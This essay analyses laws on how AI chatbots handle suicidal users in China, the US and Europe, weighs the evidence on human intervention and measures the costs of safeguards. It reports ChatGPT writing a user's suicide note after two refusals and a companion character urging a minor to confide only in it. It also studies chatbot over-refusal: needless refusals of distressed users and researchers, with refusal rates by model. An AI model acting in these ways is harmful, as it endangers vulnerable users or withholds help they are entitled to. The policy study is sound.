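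The hard part is deciding when a general-purpose chatbot has started an emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Hong would count a dialogue as emotional if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises emotions, the emotions it recognises affect its replies, and it answers in a "structured empathetic style". If a developer added a suicide classifier to a homework assistant, with gentler replies to go with it, the assistant would seem to meet at least two of the criteria. The developer might then take on the duties of a companion app because it had tried to make the assistant safer, and it could avoid those duties by leaving the classifier out.

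The draft would have let regulators issue warnings and suspend a service, but it contained no fines of its own. The final measures add fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for providers that refuse to correct a violation or commit a serious one. If people's lives or health are endangered and harm results, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. These fines apply where no other law sets a penalty. The Cyberspace Administration oversees compliance, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The measures give users a right to complain to the provider but no new right to sue it.

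The fines are trivial for a successful company. According to a Beijing Daily investigation published on July 17, 2026, the companion app Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, brought in $18.75 million in the first three quarters of 2025. At that rate, less than half a day's revenue would cover the maximum fine. An order to stop the service or removal from the app stores would hurt far more. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment.

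### Companies closed features, and users moved

Several of the largest companies partly or fully withdrew from the market. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that Tencent removed the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on June 30. ByteDance closed the feature on Doubao, and Alibaba on Qwen, the day the rules took effect. ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) notes that some companies had warned that rigid rules would hinder innovation.

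Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily (2026) that the closures were mainly due to the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the risks. Companies could not be sure what counted as emotional interaction, so they preferred to stop. Xue added that private one-to-one conversations are especially hard to regulate and that it is unknown how well the measures will work.

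Users remained just as attached after the closures, and many moved to specialised apps, some of which were poorly prepared. On the eve of the rules, reporters for Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) tested ten companion apps. Only two had a way to verify whether a user was a minor. Most of the others let people in with a code sent to their phone and didn't ask for an age, guardian or emergency contact. At least one didn't require an account. In Maoxiang's mode for minors, a character agreed to be the user's father and told the user to confide only in him from then on.

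The apps had one more day to comply, so the test shows how much they still had to do, not that they broke the rules. A provider that has never asked for an emergency contact has nobody to call. When Beijing Daily (2026) tested apps just after the deadline, the app MoMood required adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number before they could start. Maoxiang, Xingye and another app, Zhumengdao, let new users begin without an immediate identity check. When a reporter rang the number that Xingye had published for reporting harmful content, a recording said the line was out of service.

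Even MoMood's form may not help much in an emergency. The measures do not require the contact to agree to the role or even know about it, whereas OpenAI's Trusted Contact starts only after the other person accepts. A user can enter an old number or name a friend who will mistake the call for a scam. A provider could avoid many of these problems by sending the contact a short message at sign-up and asking for a reply.

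### California, New York and Washington

American states require less when a user is in danger, but some give users more power to sue. Xin (2026) compares China's draft with the laws of New York and California, and argues that American law lets users shape their relationships with AI and intervenes only to prevent extremes such as suicide and self-harm. That description is fair on crises, but "only" is slightly too strong. Singer and Sheehan note that California also requires break reminders after three hours of use, and that both states require chatbots to disclose that they are not human.

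| | California, SB 243 | New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | Washington, HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who is covered | Operators of chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Operators of AI designed to simulate a sustained humanlike relationship | Operators of AI companion chatbots |
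| Trigger | The user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The same | The same, including signs of eating disorders |
| What the operator must do | Keep and publish a protocol, and refer the user to a crisis service | Keep a protocol for detecting such statements, and refer the user to a crisis service | Keep and publish a protocol, and refer the user to a crisis service |
| Who can enforce it | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | The attorney general and injured users, under the state's consumer protection law |

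The definitions affect whether the laws protect someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot. California's definition depends on what the chatbot can do, and many general-purpose chatbots can meet a user's social needs. New York's depends more on what the company designed the product to do, so a company could argue that it built an assistant and that the user chose to treat it as a friend. Singer and Sheehan consider the scope of both laws somewhat ambiguous.

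None of the three states requires the operator to tell anyone else about the user. Washington's law allows either an automated system or a person to refer the user to help, so a company can choose the cheaper option. A blunt refusal that ends with the 988 number would satisfy the duty to refer. The more than 100 referrals that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine would also satisfy it, which suggests that the duty may achieve little on its own.

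Besides a referral, California's law requires a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, so a family could argue that harmful replies broke the law even if a hotline number accompanied them. The family would still have to show that the violation injured someone, and the cause of a death would still be disputed. But the threat of such a suit gives a company a reason to do more than display a number. Singer and Sheehan see this as the main difference from China, which prescribes particular steps and relies on the regulator to enforce them. California gives companies more freedom in how they reduce the risk and makes them liable for injuries caused by violations.

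From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. The figure will be hard to interpret because it doesn't count actual calls. It will also be higher for a chatbot that shows the hotline to every user writing fiction about suicide than for one that detects real danger and talks to the user about it. The state would learn more if companies also reported how many users clicked on the number or later said they had reached someone.

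Other state legislatures have passed similar laws on disclosure and user safety, according to Duball. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Act, takes a different approach. As introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, it would require companies to verify users' ages, ban AI companions for minors, and make it a crime to offer a chatbot knowing that it encourages suicide, or in reckless disregard of that risk, with fines of up to $100,000. It contains no procedure for helping a user at risk of suicide, whether an adult or a minor who gets past the age check.

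### Laws that reserve therapy for licensed humans

A few states require a human for treatment, though not for emergencies. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. They must approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a law the same year that forbids companies from offering AI that does the work of a mental health professional, with penalties of up to $15,000.

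Whether these laws apply depends on what a service is and how the company presents it. A company that sells an "AI therapist" in Illinois faces legal penalties, but one that sells a "supportive friend" may not, even if users tell both products the same things. The law doesn't require the second company to bring in a therapist when a user mentions suicide.

Illinois also forbids therapists to use AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states, presumably to stop software from diagnosing people. But the ban could also rule out a program that flags worrying messages clients send between appointments, which a therapist might reasonably want. In California and New York, companion apps have to respond to the same kind of message, even though no therapist is involved.

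### European limits on detection and alerts

In Europe, a company has to check whether the law allows it to look for signs that a user is at risk. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process special categories of data, including data about a person's physical or mental health, unless an exception applies. A label such as "possible suicide risk" on a named account very probably counts as health data. It would probably count even if it were wrong, because it is still a claim about that person's mental health.

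The exception that seems most relevant, for protecting someone's "vital interests" such as staying alive, applies only when the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. It covers an unconscious patient but probably not a man who is typing full sentences and refusing to call a helpline, although a lawyer could argue that acute psychosis had taken away his capacity to decide. Another exception covers substantial public interests, but it requires a basis in EU or national law, which a company can't create for itself.

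That leaves explicit consent, which favours arrangements like Trusted Contact. If a user in Lyon chooses a contact while he is well and agrees to a clear description of what will happen, the company has a reasonable basis for scanning his messages for signs of danger and alerting that contact. He must also be able to withdraw his consent at any time, even during a crisis. The legal basis is much weaker for scanning everyone's messages, because that includes users who never signed up. When Facebook introduced software in 2017 that searched posts for signs of suicide risk, it left out the European Union.

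A company could reduce the problem by doing less with what it detects. When a chatbot reads a desperate message and answers with care, it processes the message to reply, as the user wanted. Storing a risk score, keeping it for the next conversation or showing it to an employee goes further, and each needs its own justification. An automatic crisis message is therefore easier to defend under European law than the human review that might follow it.

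The penalties may also lead a cautious lawyer in Europe to conclude that noticing a suicidal user is riskier than overlooking one. GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Duan and colleagues cite Italy's €5 million fine against the maker of Replika as a sign that European regulators are getting stricter about emotional AI. That fine is more than 150 times the maximum under China's measures. The Italian authority imposed it for unlawful use of personal data and missing age checks, not for failing to help anyone in a crisis.

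### Does any law require a human to act?

Of these crisis laws, only China's draft would have required a human to answer a suicidal user, and that rule never took effect. China's final measures come closest, since they require that a guardian or friend be told about the danger, but software can send that message and the recipient has no legal duty to act. Software alone can also satisfy the American referral laws. A company could therefore comply with every crisis duty now in force in China, California and New York without employing anyone who knows how to talk to a suicidal person. Illinois requires a licensed human for therapy, whether or not the client is in danger, but lets ordinary chatbots handle a crisis without one.

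## Should a human have to step in?

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. She had moved in with her parents, who helped her find doctors and a therapist. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Her parents, her therapist and her best friend did not know how much danger she was in. Months later the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found almost 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Rottenberg had used it for recipes and cover letters, but she had also used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called "Harry", and had told Harry that she was having suicidal thoughts.

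According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT called a user brave for telling it about her agony and gave her six steps, which included seeing a professional, making a safety plan and contacting the 988 crisis line. It is unclear whether she called. ChatGPT twice refused to write her suicide note, but wrote it when she asked a third time.

The danger should have been easy to detect, since someone who keeps asking for a suicide note is clearly at risk. A message to her mother, father, therapist or friend might have been enough, but OpenAI did not introduce its Trusted Contact feature until May 2026.

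The argument for a legal duty to bring in a human makes four claims:

1. Some users are in danger that a chatbot's words will not avert.
2. A human can do things for these users that a chatbot cannot.
3. Bringing in a human does more good than harm.
4. Companies will not do it unless the law compels them.

Evidence that a crisis counsellor helps says little about whether a sister or a police officer would.

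### When advice is not enough

Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, complains that ChatGPT never assessed how likely her daughter was to attempt suicide. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first. She also thinks ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. A better chatbot could do all of this, and models have improved since early 2025, so the case partly reflects the faults of one product. But no chatbot could have sat with Rottenberg that evening or driven her to a hospital.

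A chatbot can try to get the user to someone who could step in. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little research has examined whether young people use the hotlines that social media platforms show them automatically. In a 2023 survey cited in *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline*, 6% of American adults in serious psychological distress had ever used 988 for themselves. The line was less than a year old then, so the share may have grown.

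The psychiatrist Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, knows of only one study of how many people take up such a referral (Insel, in *Chatbot Safety*). In that study, which came from the mental health app Koko, about a third of users said they would follow through. Nobody verified whether they did, and Insel suspects that far fewer actually called. A short automated programme meant to increase the use of crisis services was also tested on Koko in a randomised trial (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*).

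Many people do not act on a referral even when a human makes it. The table adds figures from *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020), a systematic review, and from *Interventions to increase help-seeking for mental health care*, a review of studies in poorer countries.

| Who got the advice | What counted as following it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Koko users | Saying they would use a crisis service | About a third |
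| Patients advised by an Indian helpline | Visiting the clinic | 16.4% |
| Callers to American crisis lines, 2003–04 | Making or keeping a mental health appointment, about two weeks later | 33.2% |
| Callers to the US national line, 2006–07 | Following through on a referral, about two weeks later | 41.9% |
| Patients screened at Peruvian clinics, who then got text reminders | At least one specialist consultation | 55.1% |
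| Callers to the US veterans' line, 2010 | In-person care within seven days | 71% of those new to the veterans' health system, 91% of those who had used it before |

The veterans' line does much better than the others, probably because it belongs to a health system that can treat the caller. Its staff can refer callers to a suicide prevention coordinator there, so callers do not have to find a clinic and work out how to pay. On the national line, 59.6% of callers with health insurance used a mental health referral, compared with 35.6% of those without it. The veterans' figures cover only 64% of eligible referrals, but even if none of the other callers had turned up, about 57% of all those referred would have received care within a week.

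Some users are therefore almost certainly in danger that a chatbot's words will not avert, although nobody knows how many. The referral figures also suggest that much of the problem lies in the steps between being advised to get help and getting it, and a company could remove some of those steps without forcing anyone to deal with a human.

### What a trained person adds

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR she would like to see a trained human "jump into the conversation" and ask what is going on. Crisis lines have long done similar work, though for people who contact them. Hoffberg and colleagues found 33 studies of how well these lines work. Only two were randomised trials, and the reviewers judged 80% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Many studies left out the callers in the most danger.

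Most of this evidence concerns how callers feel by the end of the call, and it is mixed. Two raters who listened to 100 taped calls to an Australian children's helpline found that suicidal thoughts had decreased significantly by the end, though 14% of callers were still suicidal when they hung up. In a Canadian study of 1,206 calls, suicidal urgency fell in 16% of calls, rose in 7.8% and did not change in the rest. Some callers in that last group may not have felt much urgency to begin with.

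Text chat is the setting closest to a chatbot. Gould and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, cite an earlier study in which two-thirds of suicidal people who used the American line's chat service found it helpful, and nearly half felt less suicidal by the end. That is a substantial improvement for one conversation, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how many would have improved anyway.

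Human helpers can also fail badly, sometimes in the ways people fear from chatbots. In 2003 and 2004, researchers silently monitored 1,431 calls to an American network of crisis lines. Helpers did not ask about suicidal thoughts in half of the calls and fell below minimum standards in 15.6%. In four calls, the helper told the caller to go ahead and die.

Training and experience make a difference. In the better of the two randomised trials, which covered 1,507 calls, callers had 74% higher odds of becoming less suicidal during the call if their counsellor had taken a course in suicide intervention. In the Canadian study, the danger increased in 5.4% of calls taken by people with at least 140 hours of experience and in 12.2% of calls taken by others. If a law requires only "a human", a company could comply by using newly hired contractors.

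A human can also call back. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 550 people who received follow-up calls from American crisis centres, 79% of whom said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. People can easily be wrong about what they would otherwise have done, but the need for continued contact is clear. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* reports that 16.8% of 1,656 young people who had called a Chinese hotline harmed themselves or attempted suicide within a year. The researchers lost touch with another 344 callers, who were more likely to have reported strong suicidal intent, so the true share may be higher.

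The best evidence that crisis lines save lives comes from death records. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports a study of suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34 between July 2022, when 988 replaced a ten-digit number, and December 2024. The study projected 39,901 deaths based on trends since 1999, but there were 35,529, which is 11% fewer. Suicides among people over 65, who use the line less, were only 4.5% below the projection. England, which introduced no comparable line, saw no similar fall among young people.

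The comparison between states is less convincing. Deaths were 18.2% below the projection where answered calls rose most (by 146%) and 10.6% below it where they rose least (by 24%). A straight line through those two points would put deaths about 9% below the projection in a state where calls had not risen at all. Some of the national fall therefore probably has another explanation, such as better access to treatment or a projection that was too high.

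These findings apply only partly to chatbots. Many chatbot users have chosen not to talk to a person, unlike people who contact a crisis line. None of the studies compared a counsellor with a good chatbot, so they cannot show how much a human would add. Human contact also doesn't always prevent suicide. Rottenberg was seeing a therapist, and Insel cites a report that roughly half of the people who die by suicide are in treatment for a mental disorder. Most people who die by suicide deny any suicidal intent when asked. Rottenberg's therapist lacked the information that ChatGPT had, so the strongest reason to bring in a human may be that the chatbot sometimes has information that nobody else has.

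### Help that arrives without consent

A counsellor who joins a chat can do limited harm. It is harder to decide whether a company should send emergency services to someone who has not agreed to it. The main American evidence comes from *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), which is based on reports from 988 crisis centres for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023. Drapeau directs research at Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs 988.

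| Outcome | Number | Share of all 1,968,317 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services sent with the caller's agreement | 16,779 | 0.9% |
| Sent without the caller's agreement | 16,402 | 0.8% |
| Sent, but nobody found the person | 5,578 | 0.3% |

Involuntary dispatches are rare among all calls, but their number equals about a quarter of the 66,209 calls in which the counsellor thought suicide was imminent. The fraction is approximate because centres count dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately.

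The decision also depends heavily on who answers the phone. In a 2007 sample of four centres, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Their callers may have differed, but probably not enough to explain a 17-fold gap. In a study of 491 imminent-risk calls, reviewed by Hoffberg and colleagues, volunteers' odds of sending help without the caller's agreement were more than twice those of other counsellors. Counsellors who worked longer weekly shifts did so less often and were better at reducing the danger so that nobody had to be sent. An inexperienced team at a chatbot company might therefore call the police more often than a crisis centre would.

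Drapeau's data end with the dispatch, so they do not show whether these callers lived longer or recovered faster than similar people who received no visit. A fair test would require that comparison, but randomly choosing who gets an ambulance during a suicide attempt would be unethical.

The evidence that these visits can do harm is stronger. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research linking police involvement in such crises to arrests, injuries and shootings. 988 Lifeline (2024) concedes most of the critics' points in a statement explaining why its counsellors sometimes involve the police. It warns that police are armed, that encounters with people in distress can end in death, and that an involuntary visit can leave people traumatised, ashamed and less willing to seek help again. They may also get a bill for the ambulance and the hospital,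 which makes matters worse for someone who is suicidal partly because of debt.

Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) collects accounts from people who had sought help from crisis lines. Nearly 90% of the participants did not want contact with emergency services and 80% did not want to go to hospital, according to WFYI's *Emergency interventions, lack of consent raised as issues with 988* (2024). Mad in America, an outlet critical of psychiatry, describes callers who felt misled and betrayed when police arrived. Trans Lifeline is an advocacy group, so its participants may have had worse experiences than most callers. Their wishes also don't settle whether a human should step in, because someone who is suicidal may later be glad that somebody did.

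988 gives two main reasons for overriding a caller's wishes. The first is that suicidal distress can narrow people's thinking until they see no other way out, which applies equally to chatbot users. The second is that people who call a suicide prevention service presumably have mixed feelings about dying. This reason is weaker for chatbots, because someone who tells "Harry" about their despair has not contacted a service that exists to keep them alive. Confiding in a chatbot may still be a sign of ambivalence, though.

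A company would also have to work from much less certain information. A very good classifier would have a precision of 57%, as calculated earlier, so if police were sent to everyone it flagged, 43 of every 100 visits would be to people who were not at risk. Human review would reduce that number, but a reviewer who cannot question the user is in a worse position than a counsellor on the phone. Even when a suicide attempt had already begun, counsellors in the study of 491 calls persuaded 30% of callers to accept emergency help.

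It is therefore plausible that stepping in does more good than harm when the user agrees to talk to a trained counsellor. It is also plausible for sending an ambulance when someone has already begun a suicide attempt, because they may otherwise die within the hour. The evidence does not support the claim for police visits prompted by worrying messages.

### Do companies need to be compelled?

In an interview with Whiteside, *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, the psychiatrist Allen Frances (2025) accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety, and argues that a safer chatbot would be less attractive to users and less profitable. He offers no internal documents to support the accusation. OpenAI's introduction of Trusted Contact is evidence that a company will sometimes involve humans voluntarily, though OpenAI introduced it after bereaved families had sued.

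None of the measures OpenAI has described brings a trained person into the chat. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but did not say how many people had signed up. Whiteside wants chatbot companies to spend part of their funding on services such as 988, so that counsellors are ready to take over directly. A company that pays for this bears the whole cost, while a competitor that only shows a phone number pays almost nothing. A law requiring both to pay would remove that disadvantage.

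Legal requirements can also backfire. When China's rules on emotional AI services took effect, several large companies closed their companion features. An American company with an expensive legal duty to respond to suicidal users might likewise train its chatbot to end any conversation about suicide, unless the law also forbade that.

A legal duty to involve humans would not guarantee good decisions. OpenAI's reviewers read the Tumbler Ridge suspect's messages months before the shooting and did not alert the police.

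### A stranger enters the conversation

Singer and Sheehan report that Jeremy Daum objected to China's abandoned human-takeover rule. He argued that a stranger's sudden arrival could make a crisis worse because the user thought the conversation was private.

This is a serious objection to the draft rule. A user who has spent an hour telling a chatbot what she has never told her husband may feel spied on when a staff member steps in. She may wonder how much that person has read and whether the police are coming. If she then closes the app, she will have neither the chatbot nor a person to talk to. Neither Daum nor the regulator had trial evidence, so it is unclear how often people would react this way.

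Most of the harm Daum describes comes from surprise, which a service can avoid. *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* examined an online support service in which human moderators assess users who may be suicidal. After their last assessment question, moderators took about four minutes on average to share crisis resources, mostly because they and other members kept talking with the user. But people who join a peer support group expect other people to be there. The study shows that such a handover is workable, but the researchers did not track how users felt afterwards, so it does not show that the handover helps.

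A chatbot can avoid surprising users with a warm handoff, a direct transfer to a human, by asking them first. A company could test this offer against giving users a helpline number by comparing how many people in each group end up talking to a human.

### Users who stop confiding

Daum's objection concerns the people whose conversations a human enters, but a duty to intervene would also affect everyone who hears about it. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that contacting 988 would bring the police, 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. Emergency services respond to only about 2% of calls, and in many of those cases the caller has agreed. So even if a company rarely intervenes, its users may not feel safe.

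People who report fear in a poll would not necessarily stay silent in a crisis, but there is some evidence about behaviour. A Canadian suicide prevention website, which Spahn and colleagues include in their review, asked visitors for personal information before directing them to help, and many left at that question. Chatbot users could also move to a service with fewer safeguards or, as Wilcox points out, open another account without naming a contact.

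A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose that, of all the people in danger who now confide in a chatbot, its replies keep a share *b* safe. Mandatory intervention would save a further share *s* of those who still confide, but a share *d* would stop confiding and get no help at all. The duty then saves lives overall only if

(1 − *d*) × (*b* + *s*) > *b*, or equivalently *s* ÷ *b* > *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

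If 10% of people stop confiding, intervention has to add at least 11% to what the chatbot achieves alone to break even. That rises to 69% if 41% stop, which might happen if everyone who reported this fear in the poll acted on it. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a chatbot. The better chatbots become at helping suicidal people, the more help is lost when a company scares those people away.

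One assumption in the model is that people who stop confiding in the chatbot tell nobody else. Reiley thinks, however, that without ChatGPT more of her daughter's despair would have come out in front of her friend, her therapist or her parents, and "she might be alive today". On this view, a chatbot that kept less of what Rottenberg said private would have pushed her towards people who loved her. But Reiley also describes how ashamed her daughter was of falling apart. Shame might have kept her silent even without a chatbot, and no evidence can now settle which would have happened.

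### Danger at home

For some users, the person most likely to get an alert is part of the danger. 988 Lifeline's examples are young people whose families do not know they are gay or transgender, and people with violent partners. A police car outside the house can expose them even if the officers are kind. A well-meant message may put a woman in more danger if her husband monitors her phone.

This is a strong objection to any rule that requires a company to tell a guardian or relative, as China's final measures do, but a much weaker one to bringing in a counsellor, who can ask the user which people are safe to call and whether anyone else can see the screen. A law requiring alerts to family would at least need an exception for users in such homes.

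### Nobody to hand over to

A duty to pass users on to a crisis service depends on the service existing and having room for them. In the United States, the 988 crisis line has often received close to 700,000 or more calls, texts and chats a month since late 2025, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). AJMC reports that nearly half of the states are estimated to lack the funding to meet demand. In July 2025 the federal government closed 988's specialised service for LGBTQ+ youth, a group that had accounted for about a tenth of 988's contacts.

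If 17% of the 1.5 million ChatGPT users estimated earlier to be at risk each week are American, in line with Insel's rough guess, that is 255,000 people a week. If all of them accepted a handover to 988, there would be about 1.1 million handovers a month, and 988 would have to handle about two and a half times as many contacts as it does now. Many users would decline, and some of those who accepted would have contacted 988 anyway, so the real increase would be smaller. But even one acceptance in five would add more than 200,000 contacts a month from a single company's product.

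Where the whole crisis system is in place, a counsellor is usually enough. In one American state, the contact centre resolved 78 of every 100 crises by itself (NRI, 2025). Mobile teams, which visit people in place of the police, went out to 21 and resolved 72% of those, so about six people needed more help. Where there are no mobile teams, the police may visit those 21 people instead, or nobody may come.

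Even a service willing to help needs to know where the user is. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, explains that the 988 crisis line generally routes calls by the caller's approximate location, but texts and chats by area code or zip code. A student in Boston who texts from a Texan phone number might therefore reach a counsellor in Texas who knows nothing about Boston's clinics. Outside rich countries, a more basic problem is that people referred for treatment may not go. In one Nepalese project, only two of the eight people referred did.

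A law could require companies to employ or fund counsellors, as Whiteside suggests, which would at least give users someone to talk to. But it could not supply the clinic or the mobile team, and in a country without them, requiring companies to escalate might mean requiring them to call the police.

### Offering a human without imposing one

Three designs involve a human without forcing one on the user. In the first, the user consents in advance, as in Trusted Contact. The second is a warm handoff to a counsellor. The third would give the company a duty to offer a trained person at the moment of danger, whom the user could refuse.

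| Objection | Consent in advance | Warm handoff | Duty to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's arrival may worsen the crisis | Met, because the user knows and chose the contact | Met if the chatbot asks first | Met |
| Users may stop confiding | Met for those who sign up, if the service alerts nobody else | Mostly met, if the user controls what the counsellor sees | Met, if refusing has no consequences |
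| The family may be the danger | Partly met, since a trusted person can become a threat | Met, because no relative is told | Met |
| There may be no service to call | Met if the user has a reliable friend | Not met | Met only if the company must pay for counsellors |

Consent in advance suits people who know they have bad spells and have someone to rely on, but it does little for people too ashamed to name anyone. Wilcox adds that a user whose chosen contact declines the invitation may feel worse for having asked, so a service should suggest talking to the contact first.

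The warm handoff has the most support from the referral figures, because the veterans' line did far better than services that left callers to find care themselves. But it covers just how people are transferred, so a company could offer it only during office hours or only in English. A duty to offer would close that gap if it set a maximum wait, required training and applied at night.

A law could also combine these designs by requiring companies to offer a counsellor by text within a few minutes, make the transfer a warm handoff, and let users name a contact in advance. It could reserve emergency services for cases where a trained person has talked to the user and believes an attempt has begun or is about to begin, which is close to 988's own rule. A user who logs off before talking to anyone would remain unprotected unless they had named a contact.

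Rottenberg might have refused a counsellor, just as she may have ignored the 988 number. Reiley thinks her daughter found ChatGPT's advice easy to ignore because it came as a long list of bullet points. Accepting an offer of a counsellor would have been much easier, since she could have done it with one word in the chat she already had open. If she had refused, the duty to offer would have changed nothing for her, unless her repeated requests for a suicide note had convinced a trained reviewer that she was about to act.

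## What protection costs in usefulness and autonomy

A chatbot service has to guess who is vulnerable, so its stronger safeguards also restrict some people who don't need them. One person may have a passage of a short story blocked, and another may lose the only conversation available to them late at night. Whether such losses are acceptable depends on how common they are, how much good the safeguards do, and when it is right to protect people from their own choices.

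### Who pays for stricter treatment

Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers lose access to mature topics. TechRadar reports that many objected less to the extra step than to giving the company more personal details to correct its mistake. One wrote that if OpenAI asked for a selfie, "I'll cancel my subscription and delete my account". Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reports that YouTube's age estimates also wrongly flagged "countless" adults' accounts. Neither outlet says how often adults are misclassified, and the only figure leaked from OpenAI is for minors whom ChatGPT mistook for adults.

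Other people lose frank answers about their health. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed a man for *Beyond the Single Turn* who had told a chatbot that one drink now made him tired, although he could have a couple without feeling it when he was young. He wanted to talk about ageing, but the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt infantilised because he already knew he could see a doctor, and he began to wonder what would happen to what he had told it.

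Researchers who study violence or abortion run into the same filters. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small Llama models to list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived violent injuries. They chose models that could run on the university's own servers to keep the interviews private. The models' guardrails, which make them refuse some requests, led to what they call "substantial narrative erasure". An analysis that relied on such models could omit much of what the men said about being hurt.

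Refusals can also affect some groups more than others. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), a Llama model played 627 invented people answering a survey about abortion. Across three runs, it refused to answer for 8.3% to 10.2% of them. The rate was 8.1% for white personas and 75% for those whose race was "Other", a group that must have been small. The stated reason for some refusals was that the request involved a minor. Leaving out the refused personas would therefore change the makeup of the sample as well as its size.

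The Llama models in both studies date from 2024, and newer ones may refuse less often. A novelist can also switch to another chatbot fairly easily, though someone who is desperate late at night is less likely to look for another one.

### What people say about using AI in a crisis

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. The researchers recruited them in May and June 2025 through the website and newsletter of the charity Mental Health America. Each person described the instance they remembered best. Most had quarrelled with someone, lost someone or felt an existing condition getting worse, and four were actively suicidal.

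A third said they had feared other people's judgment. Almost as many (32%) had no professional or friend available at the time, and 26% did not want to burden anyone. One respondent's only support was her boyfriend, who was also the problem. Another was in distress about being LGBTQ+, had not come out, and lived in a homophobic area.

Of the respondents, 79% were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 22% tried a coping method the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. None called a helpline, even when the chatbot repeatedly recommended one. One respondent "kept getting frustrated" by these recommendations and went to sleep.

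The 79% is not a success rate. Ajmani and colleagues recruited people who had used AI in a crisis, and those who liked it were probably more willing to spend 45 minutes writing about it. Anyone who died after such a conversation could not take part. A flattering chatbot may also satisfy people without helping them. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have called a therapist the next morning anyway. Half of the ten authors worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot.

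The survey is better evidence of what a blunt safeguard can take away from users. For some respondents, the chatbot was the only listener. But many said they often had friends and family available and used the chatbot because they dreaded talking to them. These users would still dread talking to friends and family after a filter ended the chatbot conversation.

Tang and colleagues asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. The difference between the groups is small for a sample this size. The scenarios came mostly from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so it is a little surprising that the ratings were not lower. Both groups rated the long-term effects of refusals higher (4.07) than the effects in the first hours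 (3.49).

One interviewee who went through that change was angry when ChatGPT refused to go on, and felt he was losing a friend. He later thought it "did the right thing" by telling him to get help. He also lives ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. A disabled woman in the same study got suggestions to take a walk outside, which she found worse than useless. She talks to ChatGPT partly to save her limited energy for the people she can see, and said that without it she would be "more alone and more sad".

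### How often models refuse people in distress

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight models refused when given about 3,200 social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Another model counted a reply as a refusal if it declined to engage, offered only a referral or disclaimer, or was too generic to address the post.

Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused 20.9% to 28.4% of the posts, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.5% to 18.9%, and GPT-4o-mini refused 3.3% to 7.0%. The other five models mostly refused almost none. Needless refusal looks like a fault of particular models, mainly small or older ones, rather than an unavoidable result of making models safer. The tests didn't include the extra filters of a product such as ChatGPT for Teens, which could raise the rate.

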